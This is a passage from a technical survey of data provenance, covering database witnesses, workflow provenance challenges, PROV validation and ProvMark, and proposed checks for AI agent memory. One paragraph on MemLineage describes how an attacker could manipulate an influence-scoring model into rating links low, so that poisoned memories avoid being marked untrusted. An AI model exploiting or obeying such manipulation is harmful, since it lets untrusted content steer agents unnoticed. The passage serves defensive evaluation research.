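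The same scheme can track standing. Suppose each source is either firm or tentative, a product takes the standing of its weakest part, and a sum takes the standing of its strongest alternative. The venue's figure and the final registrations are firm, and the colleague's guess is tentative, so m1 is firm. If the organisers withdraw the registrations, m1 drops to tentative, and the agent should ask for a new count.

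Derivations that share a row can't be treated as independent when calculating a result's probability. Trio, a database system for uncertain data, assigns each row a probability of being correct. In one of the survey's examples, BayTours' own entry, t1, has probability 0.7, the bus tour, t4, has 0.6 and the Santa Cruz boat tour, t5, has 0.5. The query pairs each destination with a phone number. BayTours' number belongs with Santa Cruz if t1 is correct and at least one of the two tours is. The chance that at least one tour is correct is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, so the result has probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Treating the two derivations as independent would give 0.62, which is too high because both rely on t1. The two witnesses of m1 likewise share the venue's email. They provide two figures for the number of participants but only one for the capacity, and a mistake in that email would undermine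 both witnesses.

Cheney and colleagues describe two ways to obtain such a formula. In the eager approach, the database records provenance while it runs the query, which takes extra time and storage. The lazy approach avoids that overhead by working out the provenance only on request, from the query, the result and the source data. It fails if the sources no longer exist, so it would not help with a memory product such as Memobase, which deletes them.

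Both approaches are also harder to apply to agent memory, because there is no query from which to derive the formula. A prompt containing e2, e3 and e5 shows that all three were present, but somebody still has to judge that e3 and e5 are alternatives. A mistake in that judgment carries through to every later calculation. For example, if a system records m1 as e2·e3·e5, the agent will wrongly discard the claim when the colleague takes back the guess.

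### Tests that need no view of the inside

One can also remove some of the data, rerun the computation and check whether the result still appears, instead of deriving a formula. *Data Provenance* (Glavic, 2021) sets out several such tests, which treat the query as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. In the definitions, D is all the data, Q(D) is the set of results the query produces from D, and t is the result in question. For the claim about the hall, D is the five log entries, t is m1, and Q is whatever procedure decides which claims a set of entries supports.

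| Term | Condition | Examples for m1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient set w | t ∈ Q(w) | {e2, e5}, or all five entries |
| Minimal sufficient set w | t ∈ Q(w), but t ∉ Q(w′) for every smaller set w′ inside w | {e2, e3} and {e2, e5} |
| Counterfactual cause s | t ∉ Q(D − {s}) | e2 |
| Actual cause s, with contingency set Γ | t ∈ Q(D − Γ), but t ∉ Q(D − Γ − {s}) | e3, with Γ = {e5} |

A sufficient set is the same as a witness. Sufficiency alone is a weak requirement because the whole log meets it, even with irrelevant entries like the catering quote. Requiring the set to be minimal excludes those entries.

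The most obvious test is the counterfactual one, which removes a single source and counts it as a cause if the result disappears. For m1 this finds e2 but misses both e3 and e5, because when either is gone the other still provides a number of participants. A tester who removed one entry at a time would conclude that the number of participants doesn't affect whether the hall is large enough. In an example Glavic gives from an online grocery, a query lists customers who have placed an order, and Peter has placed three. Deleting any one order leaves him on the list, so none of his orders is a counterfactual cause and the test finds nothing.

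An actual cause is a source whose removal leaves a claim without support once certain other sources, called the contingency set, have been removed. To show that e3 is an actual cause of m1, we first remove e5 and check that m1 still has support, then also remove e3 and check that the support is gone. The catering quote fails this test for m1 no matter which other sources we remove first. Every counterfactual cause is also an actual cause, with an empty contingency set.

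Responsibility measures how much a result depends on a source. Glavic defines the responsibility of a cause as 1/(1 + k), where k is the size of its smallest contingency set. For m1, the venue's email has responsibility 1, and the guess and the final count have 1/2 each. If the log contained a third independent count, the three would have 1/3 each. Responsibility doesn't reflect a source's standing, since the guess and the final count score the same.

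To find every witness by brute force, a tester must try every subset of the log. Five entries have 2⁵ = 32 subsets, of which 12 support m1. All 12 contain {e2, e3} or {e2, e5}, and their other entries don't affect whether they support m1. Each additional entry doubles the number of subsets, so a log of 50 entries has more than a quadrillion. If each test requires a language model call, even 20 entries, with about a million subsets, may be too many.

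If additional data never removes support, one minimal witness can be found with one test per log entry. The procedure starts with the whole log and removes each entry in turn, putting it back only if the claim fails without it. In the Lisbon log, going from e1 to e5 leaves {e2, e5}, while going backwards leaves {e2, e3}. Each run finds only one witness, and finding them all can take very long because there can be so many. A claim that rests on ten facts, each with two interchangeable sources, has 1,024 minimal witnesses, although its factored formula, (a1 + b1)·(a2 + b2)·…·(a10 + b10), contains only 20 sources.

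These tests also depend on Q giving the same answer whenever it receives the same data. A database query normally does, but a language model may not. If m1 disappears after one removal, the tester needs repeated runs to find out whether the missing source or chance was responsible.

### Records that describe and records that predict

Black-box tests show what the data can support, which may differ from what the computation did. If an agent wrote m1 from the final count and never opened the colleague's message, the tests would still find both witnesses. Judging the record of an actual run requires other standards. *Provenance Traces* (Cheney, Acar and Ahmed, 2008) proposes two, consistency and fidelity, for judging a trace, which is a step-by-step record of a computation in which every value has a label.

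A trace is consistent if it correctly describes what happened. If it records one value as the sum of two others, that value must equal their sum, and if it records that a condition was false, the condition must have been false during the run. Fidelity is more demanding, because a faithful trace must contain enough information to work out what the result would have been if the input had been different.

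The paper illustrates the difference with a small program that returns x + z if y is true and z otherwise. With x = 42, z = 5 and y true, it returns 47. Three traces are consistent with this run, but they lead to different predictions when an input changes.

| Trace | Prediction if x becomes 37 | Prediction if y becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| The result is 47 | 47 (wrong) | 47 (wrong) |
| The result is x + z | 42 (right) | 47 (wrong) |
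| y was true, so the result is x + z; otherwise it would be z | 42 (right) | 5 (right) |

Only the last trace is faithful, and it has to include the branch the program did not take. Whenever such a trace can be adapted to new input, the result is provably the same as running the program again from the beginning. This version of the guarantee, called partial fidelity, doesn't ensure that the adaptation always succeeds.

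A stored claim without history resembles the first trace, because it records only an outcome. The polynomial e2·(e3 + e5) is better, because it lets us predict what happens when a source disappears. But it doesn't let us predict what happens when the venue changes 120 to 98 or to 90, since both corrections affect the same symbol, e2. To predict that, we also need the values and the rule that connects them, namely that the capacity must be at least the number of participants. A memory that stores only witnesses can therefore handle deletions, but after a correction it can only identify which claims need rechecking.

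A complete list of inputs has the same limitation. Acar and colleagues describe a function that returns 6 from the inputs 1, 2 and 3. The list is correct, but it fits both addition and multiplication. If the 3 became a 4, addition would return 7 and multiplication would return 8.

*Provenance Traces* describes full traces as too bulky for large databases to record. It treats them as the most detailed provenance anyone could record, and so as a standard for working out exactly what a simpler method loses. To show how general traces are, the paper explains how to extract both where-provenance and polynomials from them. No record of a language model's run can fully meet this standard, because nobody can write down the branch that the model did not take. A memory system can save the prompt and output of a run, but to predict the outcome for a different input, it must either store an explicit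 rule with the claim or run the model again.

### Why no method always finds the smallest correct record

A list of every source that might matter won't miss a dependency, but it may be useless. In the extreme case, a system could name the entire log as the source of every claim, and no one would learn anything from the record. Ideally, a record should contain everything the result depends on and nothing else. Cheney, Ahmed and Acar (2007) prove in *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* that no general method can achieve this for a full database query language.

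They define a part of the output as dependent on a part of the input if changing that part of the input could change that part of the output. In their example, a query calculates the average molecular weight of the proteins in each chemical reaction, and one average comes out negative, which is impossible. The dependencies of that average include the weights used to calculate it and the identifiers that match proteins to reactions, because a different identifier would bring in different weights. They don't include the proteins' names, so a person looking for the error can ignore the names.

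The proof uses an older result that no program can decide, for every pair of queries, whether they are equivalent. Given any two queries, we can build a third that returns true if their results are equal or if a separate input, y, is true. If the two queries are equivalent, the third always returns true, so it depends on no input and its smallest correct record is empty. If they differ on some database, the third query's answer on that database matches y, so the record cannot always be empty. A method that found the smallest correct record for any query could therefore decide whether any two queries are equivalent, which is impossible.

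If the language is restricted to plain true-or-false expressions, a computer can in principle check every combination of values, but finding the smallest record is still intractable, as the paper shows by reduction from a well-known hard problem. Practical methods therefore include some unnecessary entries so that they never miss a necessary one. For example, a query that subtracts a table from itself always returns an empty result, which depends on nothing, but the paper's tracking method lists the whole table because it follows each operation without detecting that the two tables are the same.

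The impossibility proof covers every possible change to every possible database, so it rules out a general tool that returns a perfect answer key for any computation. A test designer can still take five particular log entries and run the procedure Q with each of the 32 possible combinations removed, provided that Q always finishes. The designer can also write a log whose dependencies are known from the start.

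### When new data removes a result

Most of the methods so far work best with monotone queries, in which adding data can add results but never remove any. The boat query is monotone because adding a tour can't remove BayTours from the list. Glavic shows that for monotone queries, a sufficient set stays sufficient when anything is added to it, and a source is a counterfactual cause exactly when every sufficient set contains it. Neither property is guaranteed for other queries.

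The Lisbon log isn't monotone. The set {e2, e5} supports m1, but if we add a second email in which the venue corrects its capacity to 90, the larger set does not. The budget claim, m2, also relies on the statement that the catering quote is the only cost. An unexpected invoice for 9,000 euros would bring the total to 31,000 and defeat m2, even though every source in its formula would still be in the log. Setting sources to zero can't reveal this, because the formula has no symbol for an invoice that hasn't arrived.

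In databases, the standard case is set difference, which returns the rows of one table that don't occur in another. Subtracting {1, 3} from {1, 2} leaves {2}. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* points out that changing any of the inputs could alter this result, even though it intuitively comes from just the 2 in the first table. If the 1 in the first table became a 4, the result would be {2, 4}, and if the 3 in the second table became a 2, the result would be empty. Under an older definition, the lineage of each remaining row is the row itself plus the whole second table. By the same principle, the lineage of the claim that nobody has corrected the venue's figure would include every later message, which is accurate but not very helpful. A memory system could instead store how far into the log it had searched for corrections.

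One could add subtraction to the polynomials and write m1 as (e2 − c)·(e3 + e5), where c stands for a correction. In *On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference*, Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011) tested this approach against 13 identities that hold for ordinary tables, with and without duplicate rows, and proved that no definition of subtraction satisfies all of them for every semiring. The problematic identity is x·(y − z) = x·y − x·z, which means that a query gives the same result whether it subtracts before or after it joins.

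The scale of firm and tentative sources is one case where this identity fails. There, the other identities allow only one definition of subtraction: a − b equals a if a is stronger than b, and zero otherwise. Suppose the venue's figure is firm, somebody has heard a tentative rumour that it is wrong, and the only estimate of the number of participants is the colleague's tentative guess. If we subtract the rumour first, the venue's figure stays firm, and combining it with the guess makes m1 tentative. If we first combine the figure and the rumour separately with the guess, both results are tentative, so subtracting the second from the first leaves zero. The hall claim therefore has either weak support or none, depending on the order of two steps that should be interchangeable.

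The identities hold for true-or-false values and for whole-number counts. Amsterdamer and colleagues also found a remedy for levels of secrecy, one scale on which the identities fail. Instead of a single level, each row carries a list of the clearances that give access to it, and subtraction removes clearances from that list. The lists make the annotations longer. For queries without subtraction, one can calculate a polynomial once and later insert any suitable values, such as counts or levels of standing. Ordinary polynomials no longer allow this when subtraction is included, so a system may have to decide in advance what kind of question it will use its records to answer.

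Totals and averages cause a different problem, because removing a source may change the result without making it disappear. In Glavic's grocery example, the prices of five items add up to $13.45. Deleting any one item still leaves a total, so a test that checks only whether a result exists would find no causes. Glavic suggests measuring each item's share of the total instead, which is about 7% for the lettuce at $0.99 and 30% for the apples at $3.99. Likewise, if an agent has stored the total cost of a workshop, a test must check whether that figure changes after a source is withdrawn, not just whether the memory still contains a figure.

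## How did scientific workflow research check its provenance records?

A scientific workflow is a series of procedures, each of which takes some data as input and produces other data as output. Scientists often use a separate program for each step. While a database query describes precisely how its result was produced, the final file from these programs doesn't show which ones ran, in what order or with what settings. Since 2006, researchers have compared the systems that record workflows and other computer activity, and have developed ways to find errors and gaps in the records.

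The provenance record for a workflow's result must include the programs and their parameters as well as the data, because two runs on the same brain scans can produce different images if somebody changed a setting. It should also include people, since a scientist who doubts an old image may need to ask whoever made it. *Workflow as Knowledge* (2026) explains that workflow systems store the plan, the history of each run and the resulting data so that scientists can compare earlier runs, reuse them or assess whether they are reproducible.

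### Fifteen steps and nine questions

In May 2006, about 50 researchers at a workshop in Chicago concluded that they needed to understand each other's provenance systems better. *The First Provenance Challenge*, by Moreau, Ludäscher and colleagues, describes the exercise that followed. The organisers gave every team the same workflow and the same nine queries, which each team had to answer from its own system's records. The purpose was to find out how the systems differed, so the challenge had no winner.

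The workflow combines four three-dimensional brain scans into an average "brain atlas".

| Stage | Program | Runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | align_warp | 4 | Compares a scan with a reference scan and works out how to reshape it |
| 2 | reslice | 4 | Reshapes the scan |
| 3 | softmean | 1 | Averages the four reshaped scans |
| 4 | slicer | 3 | Takes a flat slice through the average, one for each axis |
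| 5 | convert | 3 | Turns a slice into an ordinary image file |

The Provenance Challenge's original web page lists the inputs, outputs and settings of all 15 workflow steps. Teams could replace the programs with dummies that returned prepared results, because only the provenance records mattered.

To answer the first query, a system must find everything that led to the Atlas X Graphic, one of the three final images. It must follow links backwards from that image to the original scans. The correct answer contains 11 of the 15 steps, because the remaining four only sliced and converted the other two images.

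The second query covers the same history but excludes everything before the averaging, so a system has to stop at a named step. That leaves the averaging, one slicing step and one conversion. The third query covers stages 3 to 5 and leads to the same three steps. But the stages exist only in the organisers' description, so a system also needs information about which steps belong to which stage.

Other queries depend on details of the steps. One retrieves the averaged images made from scans that went through align_warp with a particular setting, so the record must include that setting and connect it to a result two stages later. Another finds which of these alignments ran on a Monday, so the record must also include times.

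The seventh query is to find the differences between two runs. In the second run, the user replaced each of the three conversions with two other programs, giving it 18 steps. A system must match the 12 steps that stayed the same and identify the ones that changed. The organisers let each team decide how detailed the comparison should be.

### Answers that nobody could compare

Sixteen teams took part, and most could handle all nine queries. However, the organisers could not tell whether the teams had obtained equivalent answers. Some queries were ambiguous, and the teams used inconsistent terms for what they had recorded. Some systems described how data came from other data, while others described sequences of events, such as one program writing a file and another opening it. The teams also disagreed about whether notes added by users were part of provenance.

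The result therefore shows that the systems could return answers, but not that the answers were correct. To check correctness, the organisers would have needed an answer key and a rule for deciding when two different answers are equivalent. Minimal witnesses provide such a rule for many database queries.

After the Provenance Challenge, its participants collected harder questions in *New Provenance Queries*. In one scenario, five years have passed, the file formats have changed, and the person who ran the workflow has left research. The system must still identify that person. In another, an unrelated program accidentally changes an image file after one step writes it and before the next reads it. A record limited to the workflow's own steps would show a normal history for the damaged image. Agent memory could have the same gap if another session edited a stored claim before the agent used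 it.

### A common vocabulary

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a standard for describing provenance. Moreau, Huynh and Michaelides summarise its three basic classes in *An Online Validator for Provenance*. Entities are the data or things whose history we want to describe, activities are what happens, and agents bear responsibility. An agent in PROV can be a person, an organisation or a program, so the term is much broader than "AI agent".

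Several relations connect these classes. The examples assume that the agent wrote the claim about the Lisbon hall, m1, in a single consolidation step.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity took in an entity | The consolidation step used the venue's email, e2 |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity produced an entity | The step produced m1 |
| wasDerivedFrom | An entity came from another entity | m1 came from e2 |
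| wasInvalidatedBy | An activity ended an entity's existence | A later step deleted m1 |
| wasAttributedTo | An agent bears responsibility for an entity | The venue is responsible for e2 |

An entity's described attributes stay fixed for as long as it exists. If the agent rewrites m1 after the venue corrects its figure, the new text is a new entity with its own history.

These relations preserve the lineage of m1, along with the steps and people behind it, but not its witnesses.

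### Valid records can still be wrong

A PROV record can contradict itself, because the basic standard places few restrictions on what people write in it. *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (Cheney, Missier and colleagues, 2013) therefore defines which records are valid. To check a record, a program first normalizes it by expanding abbreviations, adding facts that follow from the stated ones and merging statements about the same thing. For example, it adds an event in which each declared entity was created, even if the record doesn't mention one.

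The rules are of four kinds:

- Uniqueness rules require statements about the same thing to fit together. If one statement gives an activity's start time as 4 p.m. and another as 5 p.m., the program can't merge them, so normalization fails and the record is invalid.
- Ordering rules require events to have a possible sequence. For example, an entity must exist before an activity can use it.
- Typing rules work out from each statement what kind of thing a name refers to.
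- Impossibility rules forbid certain patterns, such as using one name for both an entity and an activity.

The program checks ordering, typing and impossibility on the normalized record. This short record is valid:

```
entity(e2)
entity(m1)
wasDerivedFrom(m1, e2)
```

It declares the venue's email and the claim about the hall, and records that the claim came from the email. This one, about the hall claim and the claim that the workshop fits hall and budget, is invalid:

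```
entity(m1)
entity(m2)
wasDerivedFrom(m2, m1)
wasDerivedFrom(m1, m2)
```

The first derivation requires m1 to have existed before m2, and the second requires the opposite. An agent could produce such a loop by writing m2 from m1 and later using m2 to rewrite m1 under its old name. Giving the rewritten claim a new name would remove the loop.

The ordering check ignores clock times because computers' clocks may disagree. A record that dates m1 earlier than the email it came from can therefore be valid, although software may flag the dates. PROV also lets users divide a document into named parts, called bundles, which are checked separately. If a memory system stored each session in its own bundle, the check would miss the loop between m1 and m2 when the loop's two halves came from different sessions.

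A record is valid here if it is consistent, even if it is false or incomplete. A record that wrongly derives m1 from the catering quote is still valid, as is one that leaves out the final registrations, or even an empty one. The online validator by Moreau, Huynh and Michaelides can catch contradictions automatically, but a tester can find a missing source only by knowing what actually happened.

### Testing recorders with a known activity

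Chan, Pasquier and colleagues (2019), in *ProvMark*, solved this problem by choosing the activity themselves. They tested Linux recorders that track programs' activity by observing their system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file. Security analysts use the resulting graphs to investigate attacks, so attackers can avoid notice through any type of activity that a recorder misses.

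ProvMark tests how a provenance recorder represents an operation, such as closing a file, by running two almost identical programs. In this example, the background program opens a file, and the foreground program opens the file and then closes it. ProvMark runs each program several times, selects two runs of each whose provenance graphs have the same shape, and discards details that differ between them, such as timestamps. It then looks for the background graph inside the foreground graph, a task known as subgraph matching, and removes it. Whatever remains is the record of closing the file. If nothing remains, the test has found no record of it.

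The researchers tested three recorders, SPADE, OPUS and CamFlow, on 22 families of system calls. All three had gaps in their default settings.

| Activity | SPADE | OPUS | CamFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing a file | Recorded | Missing | Recorded |
| Creating a symbolic link to a file | Recorded | Recorded | Missing |
| Changing a file's owner (chown) | Missing | Recorded | Recorded |
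| Creating a pipe, a channel between programs | Missing | Recorded | Missing |
| Copying data from one pipe to another | Missing | Missing | Recorded |
| Creating a special file (mknodat) | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The recorders also represented the same activity very differently. When a program renamed a file, SPADE added two nodes, one for each name, while OPUS added about a dozen. CamFlow's result showed only the new name. The developers of each recorder judged whether its graphs were correct, and several of them co-authored the paper. Their judgement is therefore less independent than the finding that a graph is empty.

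When one program started another with a call named vfork, SPADE recorded the new process but no link to its parent, a loss that a test counting only processes would have missed. The Linux log that SPADE relies on reports a call only when the call finishes. Because vfork makes the parent wait for the new process to end, SPADE received the new process's actions before the call that created it.

Provenance recorders can also miss failed actions. In one test, a user without the necessary rights tried to overwrite the system's password file by renaming another file. OPUS recorded the attempt and its failure, but SPADE and CamFlow recorded nothing.

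An empty result can come from the choice of test activity rather than a fault in the recorder. All three recorders seemed to miss the call that ends a process, but ProvMark had subtracted it because every program ends and the call was therefore also in the background program's graph. SPADE recorded nothing when a program set its group number to the value it already had, because SPADE records only changes to that number. A good test activity has to change something and not also occur in the background program.

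ProvMark also helped find two bugs in SPADE, which its developers fixed. In one, an option for combining repeated reads and writes had no effect because two parts of the software used different names for the same property. Developers can also store ProvMark's graphs and compare them with new ones after each software change. Such a comparison could have caught the lost source counts that Jayaram and colleagues found in IBM's memory system.

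Applying the method to agent memory would be harder. ProvMark handles only activities that happen the same way each time, whereas a language model may write different claims from the same messages. ProvMark is also built on the assumption that the foreground graph contains the whole background graph, since recorders generally only add information. An extra message can cause an agent to merge or delete earlier claims, so this assumption may not hold. Subgraph matching can also become very slow on large graphs, and the researchers showed only that ProvMark can handle short sequences of 10 to 20 system calls.

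### Extending PROV to AI agents

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to AI agents. It adds classes for agents, tool uses, language model calls, and the prompts and responses of those calls. It connects these to ordinary workflow steps, so a user can trace a decision back to the data and text behind it.

Souza and colleagues use the example of a metal 3D printer that builds an object layer by layer. For each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several possible settings, another program scores them, and an agent asks GPT-4o to choose. The agent also receives its decision for the previous layer. If it makes a bad choice, a user can retrieve the prompt and response, then follow the links back to the sensor data and forward to the later layers that the choice may have affected. They demonstrated five such queries on a workflow that imitated the planned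 one, but did not measure how complete or correct the answers were.

PROV-AGENT has no separate class for memory. It treats an earlier decision as data that the next step uses, which works when the system passes the decision on unchanged. Users would have to represent consolidation with the general classes for activities and data. As *AgentTrails* (2026) points out, PROV-AGENT also produces one graph per run, whereas a stored claim may come from one run and influence another weeks later. A memory system would have to link these graphs itself.

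*From Agent Traces to Trust*, the survey by Wang and colleagues, compares PROV with what agents need, including for memory. It treats a stored memory as an entity and keeps PROV's relations for use, generation and derivation, but adds two that PROV lacks, for evidence that supports a claim and for evidence that contradicts one. It also distinguishes using a source from depending on it, because an agent may read ten documents when only one affects its decision.

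The survey also changes the meaning of invalidation. In PROV, an invalidated entity no longer exists. But when the Lisbon venue corrects its figure, the first email still exists, and an auditor may want to read it even though the agent should stop relying on it. Wang and colleagues therefore use invalidation to mark a record as unreliable while keeping it.

The survey also recommends recording how each link came about. Software can log that a consolidation step used e2, but a model or a person has to judge whether e2 supports m1. The agent's own citation is the weakest kind of evidence, because an agent can cite a source that doesn't support its claim. The survey therefore warns against combining logged links and judgements into a single accuracy score.

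Other proposals from 2026 focus on memory but vary widely in how much they record. *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026) proposes versioned memory objects with machine-readable provenance and a history that software can only add to. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force refers to a format for recording the source of a belief an agent acted on and how much the agent trusted it.

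*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) arranges evidence and claims in a provenance graph and keeps several checks separate. For instance, a cryptographic signature can show who wrote a message, but not whether the writer was honest or accurate. The system does not determine whether a claim is true.

*Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026), a joint statement from a summit on AI data infrastructure, defines the provenance of a memory much more simply, as its source and a time. The statement offers this definition as a basis for discussion rather than a complete model. For m1, such a record could show that the claim came from the venue's email on a certain date, but not that a consolidation step combined the email with a number of participants.

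## Which properties should an evaluation of agent memory check?

An evaluation of agent memory can borrow a lot from database and workflow research, including exact definitions of a witness and the idea of testing a recorder on an activity whose history is already known. But a language model writes the claims in agent memory, so some of the database definitions must change before an evaluation can use them.

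### What does not carry over from databases

A language model can write different claims from the same sources. Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, had Claude Sonnet build a memory graph from 300 abstracts of cancer research, 61 of them from papers that journals had since retracted. Two builds from the same abstracts differed in 29,475 items and had no summary in common. Leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248 items. If a model samples its output at random, a tester can't separate the effect of a missing source from chance by rebuilding the memory without that source and comparing the results.

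Whether a source supports a claim is also a matter of judgement, because people can disagree about how much evidence the claim needs. Checking whether a database row meets a query's condition involves no such judgement. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues define a source as supporting a claim if accepting the source raises the warrant for the claim above a threshold. Evaluators have to set and state that threshold in advance, or nobody can reproduce their results.

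Under this definition, support doesn't always pass along a chain. A colleague's guess, "I think about 100 will come", may support "the hall should be large enough", which may support "we can sign the contract", but the guess is too weak to justify signing. In a database, we can safely replace m1 with its own formula inside the formula for m2, but in agent memory a verifier should also check m2 directly against the log entries.

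The third difference is that new evidence can defeat an old claim. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) explains that belief revision theory distinguishes two kinds of change. Contraction removes a belief without asserting its opposite, as when the colleague takes back the guess. Revision adds new information, as when the venue reports a smaller capacity.

Checking witnesses works well under contraction but can fail under revision. Suppose the venue sends a second email, c, giving its capacity as 90, which is too small, and then asks the organisers in a third email, r, to ignore c. The hall is large enough again, and {e2, e5} is still a witness for m1. If the venue withdraws r, the capacity goes back to 90 and m1 fails, although neither of its minimal witnesses contains r. A complete check therefore also tests whether anything else in the log defeats the claim.

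Finding where later evidence defeats an earlier statement requires judgement. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system in which a model proposes pairs of earlier statements and later evidence, and a verifier decides whether the two are incompatible. In its example, a later conversation about train travel leaves an itinerary intact, but a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old destination. The design doesn't guarantee that the system will find every such dependency.

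### A verifier instead of a query

For agent memory, we can replace the database condition for a witness, t ∈ Q(w), with V(w, m) = 1, which means a verifier finds that the set of sources w supports the claim m. The verifier can be a person, a language model or, for simple claims like a comparison of two numbers, a short program.

This keeps the structure of the database definitions but loses their guarantees. A verifier can be wrong, can return a different verdict when rerun, and can judge two wordings of the same claim differently. Errors also compound across verdicts. Checking that a witness of two sources is sufficient and that it needs both takes three verdicts. If each verdict has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all three are right only 86% of the time. A witness of five sources takes six verdicts, which are all right only 74% of the time.

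Asking the same question several times helps an evaluation account for variation in the model's answers. Choudhary removed the cited evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion from what was left. A conclusion counted as surviving if at least four of the five answers reproduced it, as fallen if at most one did, and as undecided otherwise. The paper reports the undecided cases separately.

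Repetition doesn't help if the verifier's training data already contained the answer. A language model trained on text about the Lisbon venue might accept {e5} alone as support for m1, because it can supply the capacity itself. Choudhary therefore distinguishes whether the model would still write a claim from whether the remaining sources support it, and measured only whether the model would still write it. When the test asked openly whether two names meant the same thing, instead of presenting the claim as the model's earlier conclusion, the models answered yes more often. Choudhary attributes this to the similarity of the names and the models' prior knowledge. Invented names and figures reduce the problem, since they can't have been in the training data.

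### Eight properties

The following eight properties are a proposal, not an established standard. They combine the database definitions with measures from 2026 papers on agent memory.

L is the set of log entries that still exist, and m is a stored claim. R(m) is the set of witnesses that the memory records for m. If a witness includes another stored claim, we replace that claim with its sources and repeat until only log entries remain. M(m) is the set of minimal witnesses that the log contains. If the memory records the hall claim m1 perfectly, R(m1) and M(m1) are both {{e2, e3}, {e2, e5}}.

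| Property | Rule | Score | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Every source in R(m) is in L | Share of recorded sources found in the log | Record and log |
| Sufficiency | V(w, m) = 1 for every w in R(m) | Share of recorded witnesses that pass | Verifier |
| Minimality | V(w′, m) = 0 for every smaller set w′ inside w | Share of a sufficient witness's sources that it needs | Verifier |
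| Coverage | Every witness in M(m) is also in R(m) | Share of M(m) that the memory records | Verifier, or a log with known witnesses |
| Standing | standing(m) ≤ the highest, over all w in R(m), of the lowest standing in w | Share of claims within this limit | Record, and a rating of each source |
| Order | Every source comes before m, and no claim leads back to itself | Number of violations | Record |
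| Withdrawal | When the sources D go, m stays exactly if some w in M(m) contains nothing from D | Precision and recall of the claims dropped | Intervention |
| Conservation | Sources before a merge = sources after it, plus those dropped for a stated reason | Share of earlier sources accounted for | Record before and after |

The rule for withdrawal assumes that nothing else in the log defeats the claim. If something else might, the tester has to run the verifier on everything that remains in the log, V(L − D, m).

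### Checks on the record

Software can check traceability, order and conservation after every change to the memory, because these checks require no judgement about meaning. Checking standing requires almost none, but someone must first rate the sources.

A program can test traceability by following each chain of recorded links until it reaches a log entry or a broken link. In the Lisbon example, m2 might cite m1, and a later consolidation step might delete m1 as outdated. The link from m2 would then be broken, and the record would no longer show that m2 depended on the venue's email. A working link can still point to the wrong source. If m1 cites the catering quote instead of the venue's email, it still passes this test.

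If a source is missing because a user asked for its deletion, the record should keep a marker that the source existed, so that an auditor can tell the deletion from a fault. Even a marker reveals some information, however. *Forget the Lineage* describes an encrypted store in which nobody can read a forgotten message or the memories derived from it, but a thief who obtains the files can still see that the message existed and how many memories came from it.

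The order check requires each source to appear in the log before the claim it supports. Like PROV's ordering check, it ignores clock times. If the agent wrote m1 before the final registrations arrived, e5 can't be a source for that version of m1. The memory may later add {e2, e5} as a second witness, but it should record when it did so.

Cycles are the more harmful failure. If m1 and m2 cite each other, and the system checks only whether a claim's immediate sources still exist, both claims pass the check even after every log entry behind them is gone. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the number of order violations rather than a percentage. Of the four possible measures they discuss for records of agent activity, this is the only one that needs no outside answer key.

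The same checks can validate the test material itself. *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) generates fictional criminal, medical and financial case files from a dependency graph. Its validator checks that the graph has no cycles and that causes precede effects, and it caught every reversed date and damaged graph that the researchers planted.

Conservation means that a consolidation step keeps the sources of the claims it merges or rewrites. Suppose the agent has stored "the hall is large enough" twice, once from e2 and e3 and once from e2 and e5, and merges the duplicates. If the merged record lists only e2 and e5, e3 is lost and the score is two out of three. Unlike the count in IBM's memory system, this score depends on which sources survive, not only on how many.

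A merge can keep every source and still damage the record. Suppose two duplicate claims have the witnesses {e2, e3} and {e2, e5}. If the merged claim has the single witness {e2, e3, e5}, conservation is perfect, but two alternatives have become joint requirements. When the memory merges duplicates, it should add their formulas, giving e2·e3 + e2·e5. It should multiply formulas only when it combines different claims into one, such as "the hall is large enough and the money suffices". A rewrite can also shorten a claim so that it no longer needs some source, so the rule allows the memory to drop a source for a stated reason.

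The standing rule uses the same scale of firm and tentative sources as the Lisbon formulas. A memory breaks the rule if m1 is still marked as firm after the organisers withdraw the registrations. The unjustified upgrades in AuthMem-Bench also break it.

When a memory expresses a claim's standing only through its wording, a verifier has to judge how confident the sentence sounds. A source's rating also depends on what the claim is about, so one source may need several ratings. The rule is deliberately cautious, so several tentative sources never add up to a firm claim, even if they are independent and agree.

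*MemLineage* (2026) shows how an attacker could get around a rule of this kind. Its system links each new memory to everything that was in the model's prompt. In one version, a second model scores how strongly each item influenced the result, and the new memory is treated as untrusted only if it has a strong link to an untrusted item. An attacker who gets the second model to score every link low can therefore keep the new memory from being treated as untrusted. Developers can set the system to treat such memories as untrusted by default, but this will also affect some good ones.

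### Checks with a verifier

To test sufficiency, the verifier receives only the claim and one recorded witness. If the memory records {e2} as a witness for m1, the test fails because the venue's email doesn't indicate how many people will come. The citation is then faulty, but the claim may still be correct, so Liu and Zhao also search for evidence beyond the sources attached to a memory.

Claims that contain several statements cause most of the trouble here. Choudhary's system asks the model to write "receipts", lists of alternative witnesses, together with each item. For summaries, the first prompt asked which facts each sentence rested on, but the system stored the answers as alternatives for the whole summary. A source for one sentence could therefore keep the whole summary in memory, even when the other sentences had lost their support. Among the summaries with a clear verdict, about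 two-thirds of these receipts were wrong, nearly always because they kept a summary that should have been removed. When Choudhary asked for separate receipts for each sentence, they agreed with the test in 100% of cases with a clear verdict after the paper retractions, and in 88% after a second kind of deletion, which removed every statement that used a certain relation.

An evaluator should therefore split stored text into single statements before scoring it. This can change how a system writes. When every sentence had a receipt, the model wrote 857 sentences of about seven words each, compared with 181 of about sixteen words before.

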